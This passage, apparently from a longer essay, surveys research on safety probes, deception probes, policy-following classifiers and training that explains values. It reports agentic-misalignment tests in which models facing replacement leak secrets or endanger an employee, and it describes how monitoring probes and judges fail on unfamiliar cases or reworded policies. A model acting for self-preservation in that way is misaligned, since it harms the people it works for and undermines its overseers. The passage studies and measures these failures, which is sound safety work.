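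The harmfulness measure was mostly right about the harmless requests that the models refused, many of which resemble "how to kill the lights in my room". This is evidence that the models represent more than alarming vocabulary. But some persuasive wording lowered the harmfulness measure itself, although the request was as harmful as before, so what the models represent still depended partly on phrasing. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the latest came out in 2024.

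### Probes on unfamiliar cases

Latent Guard did fairly well on requests that differed from its 200 examples, but many probes do not. *False Sense of Security*, which reported the false alarms about killing Python processes, also tested probes for malicious requests on unfamiliar data sets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on the kinds of data they had been trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other kinds. Some scored close to zero, far worse than guessing, so they must have relied on a feature that consistently indicated the wrong answer.

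One explanation is that the model has no general representation of harm for a probe to find. Another is that it has one, but the probe instead learned some other difference between its training examples that was easier to learn. Deception research from 2026 gives some support to the second explanation.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with ordinary training were fragile, and the problem seemed to get worse in larger models. Kumar then trained probes on text in a wider range of styles. On styles absent from training, probes for the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters scored an average of 0.979 to 0.983. This score is the chance that a probe rates a random deceptive text above a random honest one, and guessing would score 0.5. As with the coins, more varied training examples broke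 the link between the target and a correlate.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on the Qwen family of models also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Because the models' internal dimensions differ, the researchers described each state by its similarity to 48 reference examples that all the models had processed. The probe also transferred between formats and languages. The prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones, so to control for length, the researchers padded the honest prompts from an average of 42.8 tokens to 72.9, matching the others. The signal still transferred between languages.

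This can't be due to a quirk of one model, prompt length, or the words of one language. But all these models learned from similar text, so they might share a correlate, such as what people usually write when a character is about to lie.

The label *deception* may also be too broad or too narrow for what a given probe detects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes built for particular types of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe built for a type was among the three best at detecting it. Many different probes were good at detecting evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that they respond partly to a general signal of deceptive intent. A probe may therefore respond to a property other than the one it is named for. The tests were all in English, and it is unclear whether the probes would work on a system that plans and acts over many steps.

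### Correct definitions and wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model's definition of a word shows what the model means by it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

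The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The first figure is double the share of examples the models misclassified, about 27%, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models varied a lot. When producing examples, Claude 3.5 failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%. All seven models are now well out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

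The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages, because they think no person who could give such a definition would misuse the concept in this way. That is more plausible for some tasks than for others, since many people can define a sonnet but can't write one. The failures also don't show that the models' words lack reference. Putnam couldn't pick out an elm, and Bert was wrong about arthritis, but their words still referred to the same things as their neighbours' words.

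GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model's concepts are incoherent. An externalist could find this case encouraging, because the model judged its own output by a standard that the output failed to meet. A frozen copy couldn't do that unless something had malfunctioned. Still, a model might just have separate habits for writing rhymes and judging them, with nothing to make its judgments correct its writing.

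In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) looked for errors on questions that training text rarely covers. A model has probably read many sentences that imply a car is a vehicle, but few that discuss whether an olive is one. The researchers took objects and categories from a classic psychological study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, paired each object with its own category and with wrong ones, and asked both models and people whether the object belonged. Some models counted "words" as vehicles or clothing, and some counted things from other categories as weapons. The researchers showed that such mistakes can carry over into safety-relevant behaviour.

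Their standard of correctness is what people say, which makes some of the disagreements hard to interpret. The models also classed several vegetables as fruit. A botanist would agree that a tomato is a fruit, so a model that classes it as one could be deferring to experts, as Putnam did about trees. But no experts think words are a form of transport, so that answer looks more like a failure to apply the concept.

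### Classifiers that read a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways to build a classifier that follows a written policy. The traditional way is to train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy. The training data doesn't include the policy itself, so the classifier has to infer it from the labels. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read the policy along with each item and reason about how it applies before giving a verdict. A developer can therefore change the policy without retraining the model.

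The traditional classifier is close to a frozen copy. A policy reader's concept is more like "whatever the supplied policy forbids", which depends on something outside the model and can change after training. But this concept points to a document rather than to harm, so even a perfect policy reader will miss a danger that the policy omits. The ability to read policies also comes from labels, since OpenAI began developing the method by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts.

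OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compared the two safeguard models with the gpt-oss models they came from, GPT-5 and an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. In one test, the models received several policies at once and scored a point only if they judged correctly under every policy. The other columns give F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

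| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column is a strict measure. With five policies, for example, a model that was right about each one 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 47%. The safeguard models beat the models they came from by 11 to 14 points, so training on policies clearly helped.

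OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety reasoning also took up as much as 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's product launches. The company therefore often uses small, fast classifiers to decide which items go to the slower model that applies the policy. A violation that the first classifier misses never reaches the slower model, much as Alice's robot drove into lava that its classifier had labelled as something else.

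### Whether the verdict follows the policy

A model can be given a policy and still judge cases by what it learned in training. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because most policies forbid much the same things. Changing the policy while keeping the case the same tests whether the model is using the policy it was given.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took cases that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. They also shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't change the verdict. DynaGuard, the last model in the table, was trained specifically to apply written policies.

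| Model | Judged "safe" after deletion of the broken rule | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate model under ordinary conditions but the worst at adjusting its verdicts when a rule was removed. When the researchers deleted the entire policy, it labelled most content safe, as the other models did. It apparently needed some policy to flag anything, but it flagged much of the same content whichever rules the policy contained. The researchers conclude that its special training weakened its ability to adjust to rule changes, which ordinary models keep. The 64% for plain Qwen3-4B may overstate that model's ability, because it missed many violations even with the full policy and so tended to answer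 "safe" anyway.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a policy that allowed a company to keep some analytics data for up to 90 days, and a request that set the period to 90 days. After the researchers changed the limit to 30 days, the model still classified the request as compliant.

Larger changes in a policy do affect verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four models records of what AI agents had done and asked whether each agent had acted safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of the verdicts, nearly always from "unsafe" to "safe". The researchers also rewrote policies, for instance by moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the share that changed when a model was given the same prompt twice.

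The judges appear to follow mostly the policy's meaning and, to a small extent, its wording. Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to changes of meaning and wording with comparable strength, but this is hard to reconcile with figures of 32 to 71% for meaning and 9.1% for wording. Wording still matters more than it should, since the verdicts that changed under a rewrite were often on cases where human annotators had agreed. A much larger model, GPT-5.6, showed no extra changes under the rewrites, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

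*SingGuard* (2026) describes a remedy much like moving the coin in some of the training levels. It takes a case, edits the rules by adding an exemption or widening a prohibition, and relabels the case under the edited rules. The same case is then "safe" in one training example and "unsafe" in another. A model that memorised which kinds of content are bad would get one of the two wrong, so training favours models that use the rules.

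### Teaching the reasons as well as the examples

Most of these remedies rely on adding cases in which the correlate fails. When trainers don't know what the correlate is, they might do better to tell the model what the examples are examples of, as Putnam's teacher did by using the word "liquid".

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the idea by fine-tuning two copies of a Llama model on the same data, which contained only preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider value. Before the fine-tuning, one copy trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. After the fine-tuning, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothing, while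 the second endorsed more pro-American opinions.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations that labels alone don't determine what a model learns. The two copies were trained on identical examples but generalized differently to new cases because they had first been trained on documents that gave different explanations. Internalists and externalists can both accept this, because the documents changed the models' internals as well as their history.

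The method also worked on a more serious problem, *agentic misalignment*. In these tests, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may soon be replaced and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote a document about how an AI should regard its own replacement and taught it to two Qwen models before fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations. Rates of harmful action fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning, without that earlier step, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough fine-tuning data, however, the second model did about equally well either way.

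Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared actions with reasons more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on new responses to the same kind of scenario, in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of what it was doing, brought the rate down to about 3%, although the assistant behaved correctly in both sets.

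Some of what a model learns from examples that resemble the test may also be specific to that kind of scenario. This apparently happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations reduced misaligned behaviour as much as the test-like scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

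A model can evidently learn a good description of a character's values without using all of it as its own standard. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks about a question and when they asked what the model itself thinks.

It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the reasons themselves. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box and then asked it about other subjects. They varied the sentence that came before each training answer:

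| Before each training answer | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| A remark that this is one question from a larger set | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The remark about a larger set does not mention boxes, yet it produced most of the effect, and the researchers cannot explain why. Other irrelevant sentences produced results between 21.5% and 62.5%. The most effective sentence was also a weak reason, since it stated a general rule without explaining why anyone should follow it. Responses that spelled out the rationale also did better in a more realistic test of concern for animals. In a separate experiment on a larger model, harmless later training could erase a behaviour that alignment training had taught.

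Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving a model reasons for its rules helped little. They taught a model the same five rules in three versions. One gave no reasons, one said that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. After being rewarded for breaking the rules, the three resulting models followed them about equally badly. They also differed little on other tests of honesty and misalignment.

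This doesn't flatly contradict the cheese experiment, where the reasons determined how the model extended its examples to cases that training hadn't covered, and nothing in the later training opposed them. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the rewards opposed the reasons. Those reasons also gave the model an odd account of what is wrong with harm, as in "don't help people cause serious harm, because America's lead in AI depends on trust". A reason that explained the rule better might have held up better, but no one has shown this.
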